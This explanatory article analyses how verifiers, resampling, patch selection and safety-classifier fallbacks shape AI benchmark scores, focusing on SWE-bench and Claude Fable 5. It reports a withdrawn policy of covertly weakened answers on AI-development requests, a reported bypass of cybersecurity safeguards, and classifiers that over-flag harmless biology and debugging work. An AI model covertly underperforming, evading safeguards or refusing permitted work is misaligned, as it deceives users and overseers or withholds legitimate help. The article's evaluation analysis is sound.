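A checker helps only if correct programs pass it more often than incorrect ones, and Claude Fable 5's test suites apparently passed incorrect programs more often. That figure is based on seven repositories, with a 95% interval from 1% to 29%, so it's weak evidence about the model. It could also reflect the kind of mistake a strong model makes, if the model fails to test the same cases it overlooks when writing a program. The evidence for the false alarm rates is stronger, and they are high for all four models. They may overstate the problem somewhat, because a model's own program is more likely than someone else's to follow the model's interpretation of an ambiguous specification.

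False alarms also matter more than the original argument allows. They only add time if the checker never accepts a wrong program, but otherwise they also lower the share of accepted programs that are right. If half of all attempts are right and the checker passes all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, 91% of accepted programs are right. If it also rejects half of the right ones, the figure drops to 83%.

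In one *VerifierBench* batch, about a third of the 222 checkers rejected every correct program. Stroebl and colleagues had been unsure whether such checkers arise in practice. Human-written tests can be faulty too. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one solution failed.

### Raising the ceiling

The obvious reply to the ceiling argument is to improve the checker, and sometimes a small change is enough. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied programs that models had repaired after a software library changed its interface. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a test on a typical input accepted 51.7% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge case cut this to 11.4% without rejecting any correct repairs. If half of all attempts were right, wrong programs would fall from 34% to 10% of those accepted.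 For another model, the acceptance rate for wrong repairs fell less, from 71.3% to 48.1%, on a sample of only 23.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, show the effect of checker quality over several rounds. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and simulated checkers with different error rates. Each round tries every remaining question once and removes those with an accepted answer. The table gives the share of questions with a right answer accepted:

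| Simulated checker | 1 attempt per question on average | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 46.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| 2% of wrong answers pass, 10% false alarms | 41.8% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| 8% pass, 15% false alarms | 39.5% | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| 25% pass, 5% false alarms | 44.2% | 63.1% | 63.1% |

The ranking of the checkers depends on how many attempts are allowed. With one attempt, the last checker is the best of the three imperfect ones because it raises few false alarms. By three attempts, it has accepted an answer to practically every question, and more than a third of those answers are wrong. Allowing more attempts after that changes almost nothing.

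The table also shows that the ceiling can matter little when the checker is good. Iyengar proves that misses can lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the average share of wrong answers that pass. If a checker passes 1% of wrong answers, misses lower the success rate over five attempts by at most five percentage points. *T1* (2025) similarly finds that, in a toy setting with two equally likely answers, a less noisy checker always makes choosing among several attempts more accurate. It proposes having the checker use tools to filter out wrong solutions.

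Adding more judges is less dependable, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on the science questions of GPQA.

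Others propose more varied attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives how the range of a model's answers and the checker's error rates together limit what sampling can achieve, so variety should matter in principle. Adding a second model increases coverage only if that model does better on the tasks the first still fails. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly do poorly on the same MATH problems, and their solve rates have a correlation of 0.80. Stroebl and colleagues did not test more varied sampling, so their results don't rule out this approach.

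### Checkers that hold the answer key

Some studies of regeneration make the opposite mistake and use a checker that is too accurate. Researchers call a checker that is always right an oracle. A proof checker comes close in practice, but for most questions an oracle has to use the benchmark's answer key, which no deployed system has.

Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, report results both with and without the key. Their method stores examples of a model's past mistakes, with corrections by a stronger model. When the checker flags an answer, the model starts afresh, once, with the most relevant examples in its prompt. Without the key, the model judges its own answer. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was as follows:

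| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, ordinary prompt | 61.2% | 64.2% |
| One attempt, stored examples in the prompt | 66.0% | 68.2% |
| Regeneration, model checks itself | 69.9% | 68.1% |
| Regeneration, checker has the key | 76.9% | 75.9% |

Without the key, regeneration gives Llama no benefit over showing it the examples at the start. GPT-3.5 still gains about four points, compared with eleven with the key. These are old and fairly weak models, and a current one may judge its own answers better. But results with and without the key measure different things, and only the third row describes a regenerating system that someone could deploy.

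An oracle's feedback reveals more when a question has few possible answers. On a yes/no question, one flag reveals the correct answer. Reflexion, an older method that Li and colleagues ran with the answer key, lets a model reflect on its failures over several rounds. With it, GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice legal questions rose from 62.1% after two rounds to 92.6% after five. Better reasoning may explain some of the gain, but a model that just tried the remaining options would improve too.

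The answer key also protects every correct first answer, since an oracle never flags one. A real checker sometimes does, and the replacement may be wrong. Li and colleagues counted these changes for GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers. They compared their method with Reflexion when the key was available and with ST CoT, which asks the model to think again when it seems uncertain, when it was not:

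| Method | Key available | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers turned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | Yes | 0% | 46.55% |
| Reflexion, 5 rounds | Yes | 0% | 10.47% |
| Their method | No | 4.48% | 38.63% |
| ST CoT, 4 rounds | No | 13.95% | 8.77% |

Whether such changes raise accuracy depends on how often the model was already right. GPT-3.5's first-attempt accuracy on this benchmark was about 41%, so per 100 questions ST CoT spoiled roughly 5.8 right answers and repaired 5.2 wrong ones, a small net loss. The paper's own method repaired far more answers than it spoiled. But if its two rates stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time, it would spoil 4.0 answers per 100 questions and repair 3.9. A method that works well on a weak model can therefore be useless for a strong one, unless its checker also raises fewer false alarms.

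A better checker can keep this damage small without an answer key. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill in text block by block and regenerate a block when the checker gives it a low score. The experiment changed only the checker and kept the regeneration procedure fixed. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy was 68.7% without regeneration, 67.9% when the model judged its own work, and 78.8% with a checker trained on the model's past successes and failures. With the trained checker, regeneration repaired 154 of the 413 wrong answers. Since the net gain was about 133, it must also have spoiled about 20 answers that were right the first time, which the two accuracy figures alone would not show.

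## Discarding failed patches before scoring on SWE-bench

Benchmark scores can also come from filtered output. A laboratory may have its system write several solutions to each problem, discard the bad ones and submit only the most promising for scoring. The published score then measures what the system delivers, and it can be well above what the model achieves in one attempt.

The best-documented examples involve SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the patch must pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the second set checks that the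 patch hasn't broken anything else.

An attempt here is a whole agent run that ends in one patch. Within an attempt, the model may edit, run and revise the code many times, so even a single-attempt score can reflect a good deal of self-correction.

Filtering before scoring also differs from the retry loop described at the start, because the system usually makes the same number of attempts on every issue up front, whether or not the first one is good. Hard issues then don't weigh more heavily in the total, so the per-attempt failure rate is a fair estimate of the first-attempt error rate.

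### Two scores for Claude 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gave two scores for each of two new models. Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% of the issues and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7%, using a simple setup with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. With a procedure that Anthropic called "high compute", the scores rose to 79.4% and 80.2%. The procedure had three steps:

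1. Sample several patches for each issue in parallel.
2. Discard patches that break the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
3. Have an internal scoring model choose one of the remaining patches.

Opus 4's failure rate fell from 27.5% to 20.6% and Sonnet 4's from 27.3% to 19.8%, so the procedure removed roughly a quarter of the failures. Opus 4 solved about 35 more issues and Sonnet 4 about 38 more. The scores without the procedure are presumably averages over several runs, since a single run over 500 issues can only produce scores in multiples of 0.2 points.

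The regression tests can't show whether a patch fixes the issue, since a patch that changed nothing would pass them. The scoring model has to judge that. The regression tests overlap with the final scoring, because the benchmark runs the project's existing tests as well as those added with the official fix (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-ABS*). The filter can therefore remove patches that would have failed anyway. This seems fair, since a developer working on the project would also have the existing tests.

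Anthropic disclosed the procedure, stated that it used no hidden test information, and published the single-attempt scores alongside the higher ones. It did not disclose the share of patches discarded, the cost or the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the gain took three attempts per issue or 300. The share discarded would also be useful because a patch that breaks existing features is a serious failure for someone who runs the model once on a project with few tests.

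### When a right patch exists but the system picks another

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in much more detail. The system made ten attempts at each issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each attempt, the model wrote a patch and a test and could revise both over several rounds. To choose a patch, the system ran all ten tests on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most tests. The model then wrote further tests to distinguish between those three.

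The results for the 500 issues were as follows:

| | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten patches was right | 349 | 69.8% |
| The chosen patch was right | 287 | 57.4% |
| A randomly chosen patch would be right, on average | 229 | 45.8% |

The system failed on 213 issues. For 151 of them it never produced a correct patch, and for the other 62 it produced one but selected an incorrect patch instead. A better selector can help only with those 62.

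The first row is coverage, and the score is coverage multiplied by the chance of choosing well when a right patch exists:

57.4% = 69.8% × 82.2%

Choosing a patch at random would have succeeded on 65.6% of the issues that had a correct patch, so the selector closed about half the gap between random and perfect selection. Only an oracle could close all of it, so *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), which samples eight patches per issue, treats coverage only as a diagnostic.

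Ehrlich and colleagues also pooled their chosen patches with those of four leading leaderboard entries, which gave five patches per issue. At least one patch was correct for 80.8% of issues, but the selector chose a correct one for only 66.2%. The best single entry had scored 62.8%. Here the selector closed only about a quarter of the gap between choosing at random and choosing a correct patch whenever there was one.

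Some of the gap may be impossible to close. OpenAI audited 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that 35.5% had tests requiring details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. If one attempt in ten happens to use that name, coverage rises, but a selector without access to the tests could not identify that patch as the one to submit.

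Stricter filtering can also throw away correct patches. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) used model-written tests to discard patches from leaderboard systems. A larger share of the remaining patches was correct, but the filtering kept only 47.9% to 72.8% of the correct patches.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses a trained selector instead. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, reports that it solved 60.6% of issues with one attempt and 66.4% with five. The selector, which he calls a critic, is a separate model that predicts whether a run will pass its tests. In training, the last step of a run gets 1 if the patch passed every test and 0 if it didn't, and each earlier step gets 0.99 times the next step's value. Wang's team preferred training a critic to prompting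 an existing model to choose, because a prompt that raises a benchmark score may not work as well on other tasks.

As failure rates, the results compare like this:

| System | Attempts per issue | One attempt | Chosen patch | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | not disclosed | 27.5% | 20.6% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not disclosed | 27.3% | 19.8% | 27% |
| OpenHands | 5 | 39.4% | 33.6% | 15% |
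| CodeMonkeys | 10 | 54.2% (average of ten) | 42.6% | 21% |

The last column isn't a ranking of selectors, because the systems used different models and different numbers of attempts.

### Do weak tests favour filtered entries?

In all these figures, a patch counts as right if it passes the hidden tests, but some wrong patches also pass. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and looked for submitted patches that behaved differently from the official fix. Two of the authors then reviewed the differences by hand. The team also repaired the software that reads the test logs, which had misread many test names. Together, the two changes exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had labelled as passing, 169 of them on SWE-bench Verified and the rest on SWE-bench Lite.

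The effect on scores was small. The audit found too few tests for only 26 of the 500 Verified issues, and the leading entry fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. But later audits suggest that it missed a lot. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* used GPT-5 to write tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches, and these tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 entries.

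The true figure may be lower than 19.8%. On 53 issues, the new tests initially checked for details specific to the official fix and had to be corrected. Excluding those issues reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683. Some of the other rejections are debatable too. One new test supplies a database password as a number instead of text, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it.

Weak tests may raise the scores of filtered entries more than those of single attempts. As the earlier ceiling argument shows, resampling favours any patch that passes the check, whether or not it is correct. A critic trained on test results learns to predict whether a patch will pass, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. But a selector that runs its own tests might remove wrong patches that the hidden tests would miss.

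Nobody appears to have measured this. A proper study would use stronger tests to rescore both the chosen patches and a random sample of all the attempts they were chosen from. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a collection of 82,579 patches for studying how well tests reject wrong code, would not answer the question, because it labels a patch as correct when it passes the official tests.

The closest available evidence comes from *SWE-ABS*, which rescored the same models in a minimal setup and inside fuller systems. The table gives the share of passing patches that the stronger tests rejected, calculated from the scores before and after:

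| Model | Minimal setup | Fuller systems that name the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.3% | 16.9% to 22.1% (four systems) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.9% | 14.4% (one) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.5% | 15.5% (one) |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 14.8% to 21.5% (three) |

If anything, the minimal setup gains more from weak tests. But this is weak evidence about filtering, because the fuller systems also have different tools and prompts, and some may make only one attempt per issue. It is still unclear whether Sonnet 4's 80.2% is more inflated than its 72.7%.

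### A fair score for a system and a misleading one for a model

For someone who wants issues fixed, the higher score is a fair result. The filter used only tests that a developer would have, and a team that can afford ten attempts per issue has no reason to judge its system by a single attempt. The score should be reported with its cost, though. CodeMonkeys cost about $2,292 for the 500 issues, or $4.58 each. Writing tests and patches accounted for 79% of that and selection for only 6%, so the cost depends mainly on the number of attempts.

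The 80.2% score is misleading for someone who plans to run Sonnet 4 once per issue. They should expect about 273 failures on 1,000 similar issues, rather than the 198 that score implies. Customers also couldn't reproduce the higher score exactly, because it depended on Anthropic's internal scoring model. By contrast, Wang's team released its critic, and Ehrlich and colleagues released their code and all their patches.

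These two readings are compatible as long as both scores are visible. But when a chart compares one company's selected patches with another company's single attempts, the gap between the bars reflects both the quality of the models and the number of attempts.

SWE-bench's maintainers deal with this by keeping separate results for bare models. The full leaderboard accepts any kind of system, including those that make several attempts and review them. For the "bash-only" results, every model uses the same simple agent, which has only a command line and which the maintainers avoid tuning for higher scores. Bash-only scores from versions 1 and 2 of the agent may not be comparable, because version 2 changed how models issue commands and stopped setting the sampling temperature to zero.

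The separation removes the effect of better tools as well as that of repeated attempts. In the leaderboard data that *SWE-ABS* collected, Sonnet 4 scored 64.8% in the bash-only setup and 72.4% with a fuller set of tools. The tools therefore added 7.6 points, about as much as Anthropic's sampling and selection did. A bash-only score is good for comparing models but may understate how well a product built on one of them performs.

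### How laboratories report attempts in late 2026

Laboratories now often run each task several times and average the results. Unlike choosing the best run, averaging leaves the expected score at the single-attempt rate and makes the estimate more precise. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding scores for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted. OpenHands also made five attempts per issue, but it used them to raise the score.

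Google likewise runs each task five times in Android Bench, its benchmark for Android development, but averages only the completed runs. The *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* from Verdent, which makes a coding agent, gives success rates for a single attempt and for up to three attempts. Unless a selector picks the patch, the second rate is coverage and shouldn't be compared with the high-compute scores for Claude 4.

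SWE-bench Verified is becoming less common in these reports. A table in R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for Fable 5 in June 2026 but no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February, citing flawed tests and signs that the official fixes had appeared in models' training data. Its audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 issues. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 issues, so it must pass the tests on most of the flawed ones, which would be easier if it had memorized the official fixes.

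Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists SWE-bench Pro among its coding evaluations but not SWE-bench Verified, and reports multi-agent results in a separate section. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark with 1,865 problems. *SWE-Bench Pro*, by Deng, Da and colleagues, introduced it with single-attempt scores from one shared setup, where GPT-5 scored highest at 23.3%. By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached 80.0%.

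The newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, also has weak tests. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 of its problems, and on 97 of them at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

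## Claude Fable 5: flagged requests answered by another model

The 95.0% score that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified may include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that stop it from responding when they detect a risky topic. Opus 4.8 can then answer instead, and Anthropic notes in the system card that Fable 5's scores include these fallback answers.

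Unlike all the checkers described so far, these classifiers look for danger and ignore correctness. They let through a wrong answer about tax law but may block a perfect answer about a virus. They also stop many requests before Fable has written anything. A flag is therefore no evidence that Fable made an error. A score with fallback hides how often the system withheld Fable's answer and which model wrote the answer that was scored.

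The earlier formulas don't apply here either. They assume that a checker flags wrong answers more often than right ones, so that regeneration lowers the error rate. Here the delivered error rate can rise or fall, depending on whether Opus does worse or better on the flagged requests than Fable would have.

At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most questions about biology or chemistry went to Opus. Anthropic also gave a small group of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Mythos's scores show how Fable might have done on the requests it did not answer.

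### From a hidden limit to a visible switch

One safeguard originally had Fable answer with reduced ability, rather than switch to another model, when a request concerned the development of frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The user got no notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes how researchers found the policy in the 319-page system card within hours of the release.

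Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original wording, which adds that the affected requests would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent only an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. They probably sent much more than average, which would make the share lower, but a laboratory that trains models could still have received weakened answers often.

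This arrangement was the worst for measuring errors because a deliberately weakened answer looks exactly like a mistake by Fable, whereas a refusal leaves a record and a fallback answer is labeled with another model's name. An evaluator testing machine learning engineering would have counted the weakened answer as a mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which says that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests of this kind now fall back visibly to an Opus model, as flagged requests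 about biology or cybersecurity do. A spokesperson told Goldman that the change may lead to more flags on harmless work.

### Where the system records the switch

What happens after a flag, and what trace it leaves, depends on how someone uses Fable:

| Way of using Fable 5 | After a flag | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus answers automatically | Notice to the user |
| API, default setting | The user gets a refusal | Reason and category in the response |
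| API, fallback switched on | Another model answers | Response names the model and lists the attempts |
| Some other interfaces, including Claude Code | Opus answers automatically | Separate event in the session log |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out the difficulty with the last row. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a log event but did not mark it in the answer text. Evaluators who wanted to know which model had answered had to search the logs and separate the tasks themselves.

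The API keeps a fuller record. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the `usage.iterations` field lists every attempt with its model and token counts, including attempts that the classifier stopped. But the rest of the response is easy to misread in at least three ways.

After a fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over and usually sends later turns of the conversation straight to it. Those turns have no handoff marker because no classifier stopped them. A researcher who counts handoff markers will therefore miss most of the older model's answers in a long conversation.

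When the API streams an answer, it sends the text piece by piece as the model writes it, and a classifier may step in partway through. The fallback model then continues from the text already written, so the answer contains text from both models. Because the opening event has already named Fable, software that reads the model's name only from that event will attribute the whole answer to Fable. Without streaming, the API omits the partial text and the fallback model starts from the beginning.

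Cost estimates based on the headline token counts can also be too low. Those counts cover only the attempt that produced the final message and omit discarded work, some of which Anthropic bills for.

Fable can also decline a request itself, so a refusal has to be checked before it is attributed to a classifier. Anthropic says in a billing guide that the API gives both cases the same stop reason, "refusal", and uses a separate category field to identify the classifier. Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback. The UK AI Security Institute documents the same rule for the Fable option in Inspect, its evaluation software.

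### How evaluators scored flagged tasks

Evaluators had to decide how to score flagged tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release. Opus, the fallback model, answered in about 8% of tasks, and Artificial Analysis counted those answers like any others. Scored this way, Fable got 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and ranked first.

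Vals AI, which runs its own suite of benchmarks, also switched the fallback on, but published a second set of scores in which every task with a fallback counts as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains the reason for using a fallback, a high rate of refusals on questions related to biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeats the exercise for the successor that Anthropic released on September 1, this time with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models. The two rules give very different pictures on some tests and almost the same picture on others:

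| Test by Vals AI | Model | Fallback answers count | Fallbacks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the graduate-level science questions, shows the largest gap. The stricter rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.6-percentage-point difference between its two scores comes entirely from correct answers by Opus, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have flagged more than 44.4%, the total share of failures under the stricter rule. Fable was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered.

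The published score of 55.56% mostly reflects how many questions the biology and chemistry classifiers flagged. The 93.18% looks much more like a normal score and is close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, but about two fifths of it comes from Opus's answers. Neither score therefore measures what Fable knows about science. A blended score hides refusals most when the older model is nearly as good as the new one, because substituting the older model's answers then hardly changes the total.

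The strict rule is still defensible. A developer who uses the API with its default settings gets a refusal and no answer, so for that developer the task failed. People who use the apps get the blended result. Which result matters to a reader depends on what they plan to run.

### Why an average can conceal the refusals

Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's Vals Index by only 0.22 points but its GPQA Diamond score by 37.6. Averaging can't explain a difference this large, because if GPQA Diamond had even 1% of the weight in the index, its drop would have lowered the index by 0.38 points. The index must therefore consist almost entirely of other tests, which the classifiers seldom flagged. The small change in the index doesn't show that refusals matter little on tasks that provoke them more often.

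Dilution is a more likely problem for the Artificial Analysis index, which does include GPQA and other science questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable scored 5.7%, or about 3.5 points, higher than Opus 4.8 on this index. If GPQA made up a tenth of the index and Fable's GPQA score fell as far as it did at Vals AI, Fable would lose 3.8 points on the index and fall behind Opus. The actual weights may differ, but this illustration shows that first place could depend on the scoring rule.

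Fable's lead looks safer on Humanity's Last Exam, another science-heavy test, with very difficult questions from many fields. Fable scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus, with fallback on 9% of tasks. If Opus did about as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, removing its correct answers would lower Fable's score by roughly four points.

The most extreme case is ProgramBench, in which a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5, meaning that the older model answers everything. Anthropic's system card gives no measured rate. According to the card, it lists no separate Fable score because the central task falls into a category that the cybersecurity classifiers block.

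That was the right decision, because a blended score would have looked plausible. Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93%. A reader who saw 88% reported for Fable would not have guessed that Fable had contributed nothing to it.

### How many of the assisted tasks passed

When an evaluator publishes the score with fallback, the score with assisted tasks counted as failures, and the number of assisted tasks, a reader can work out how the older model did. Vals AI reports that a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. (The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Vals AI presumably ran each one three times.) Fable 5.1 passed 227 tasks (85.02%) with fallback and 211 (79.03%) when assisted tasks count as failures, so 16 of the 23 assisted tasks passed.

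The same calculation works for SRE Bench, where a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 211 of 244 passed (86.5%) | 28 of 67 passed (41.8%) |
| With help from a fallback model | 16 of 23 passed (69.6%) | 32 of 195 passed (16.4%) |
| All tasks, fallback answers count | 227 of 267 (85.0%) | 60 of 262 (22.9%) |
| All tasks, fallbacks count as failures | 211 of 267 (79.0%) | 28 of 262 (10.7%) |

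The first row gives a third possible score, which covers only the tasks that Fable finished alone. On SRE Bench it is almost four times the strict score. It isn't a reliable measure of the model's true ability, because the classifiers don't flag tasks at random and may flag the hardest ones or the easiest. This is the earlier problem of dropping flagged requests, except that the remaining tasks are the ones that look safe, which may have little to do with how hard they are.

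The logs give only a range for Fable 5.1's score without the classifiers, because the model might have failed every assisted task or passed them all. On Terminal-Bench the range is 79.0% to 87.6%, which is narrow enough to be useful. On SRE Bench it is 10.7% to 85.1%, so the test shows very little about the model itself.

Results for Mythos 5 can narrow the range for the older version. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench on three models with the same software and effort setting. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier flagged a request and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

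If Opus had trailed by its usual 5.3 points on the diverted trials, Fable would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score was 84.3%, which implies that the pass rate on the diverted trials was roughly 18 points lower than Mythos 5's, assuming Fable and Mythos 5 did equally well on the other trials. The classifiers may flag the kind of task where the newer model is much stronger. Taking over another model's half-finished work may also be harder than starting from scratch. Chance could also explain a good part of the gap, since Fable's actual and expected scores differ by only 2.6 points on a benchmark with 89 tasks.

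### A combined score that does not add up

The published results of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, separate the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those that the safeguards diverted to Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6% of the diverted tasks, and 22.0% of the two groups combined. The article also reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks.

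These numbers are not consistent if the combined rate is an ordinary average over tasks. With 35% of tasks diverted, it would be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

The diverted share must be about 15% to produce 22.0%. Rounding in the published figures could put the share between 13% and 17%, far below 35%.

The two figures may refer to different sets of tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* mentions a full leaderboard and a smaller one that leaves out tasks requiring licensed software or data. The 35% could also count something other than diverted tasks, such as individual refusals, or the benchmark could weight its tasks unequally. These explanations are guesses, so the 35% shouldn't be used to reconstruct the score.

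The switch to Opus is a more likely reason for the difference between 22.8% and 17.6% than the difficulty of the diverted tasks, which don't seem to have been harder for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks and, if the article's comparison refers to the same untouched tasks, 23.8% of those. It must then have passed between 24% and 26% of the diverted tasks, whichever of the two shares is right.

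The effect on the combined score is less than one percentage point. It matters a little more when comparing companies, because Fable trailed GPT-5.5 by 1.0 point on the unaffected tasks and by 2.0 points overall.

### Sessions, tasks and tokens

Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis found fallbacks in about 8% of tasks. For Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of output tokens (units of text). These figures are percentages of different things (sessions, tasks and tokens), so they can't show a trend or be used to check one another.

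The same log can yield very different rates depending on whether a report counts conversations that used the fallback model, requests it answered, or requests the classifiers flagged. Suppose there are 100 conversations of 20 requests each, and a classifier flags the eleventh request in five of them. Under the API's routing, the fallback model normally answers that request and the nine after it. The fallback rate is then 5% of conversations and 2.5% of requests, although the classifiers flagged only 0.25% of requests.

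The share of tokens also depends on task length. A science question usually takes far fewer tokens than a long coding task, and most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis saw in June were on science questions. Fable 5.1's 4% of tokens could therefore correspond to a much higher share of tasks.

Even with the same denominator, fallback rates would differ between benchmarks and ordinary use. Someone who drafts letters may never see a fallback, while a benchmark of graduate-level science triggers them constantly. Anthropic's 5% figure is an average over all its users, so it is a poor estimate for a biology laboratory. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

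### Scores that change when the classifiers do

Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time without changing the model. It first did so on a large scale after June 12, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that access would return on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

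A change like this can sharply lower a debugging score even though the model stays the same. Suppose a benchmark scores fallback answers as zero, and Fable's score falls from 80 to 24 once the new classifier is running. If no tasks triggered a fallback in the first run, and Fable does as well as before on the tasks it still finishes, about 70% of tasks now trigger a fallback. A reader who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that Fable had become worse at debugging.

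After Fable's return, Mercor measured a drop in its score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. Most of the drop was in one half of the test. On tasks that require diagnosing faults from the data a running system produces, Fable's pass rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other half, which involves connecting pieces of software, it fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. The average fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, which overstates the loss for someone who builds integrations and understates it for someone who diagnoses faults. Fable's score on Mercor's more general benchmark of agent tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

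Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, but now to Opus 5. Scores for "Fable 5" on the same biology test in June and September can therefore differ because the classifiers flagged fewer questions, because a better model answered the flagged ones, or both. The 55.56% on GPQA Diamond predates this update and is probably lower than what users of Fable 5 would get today.

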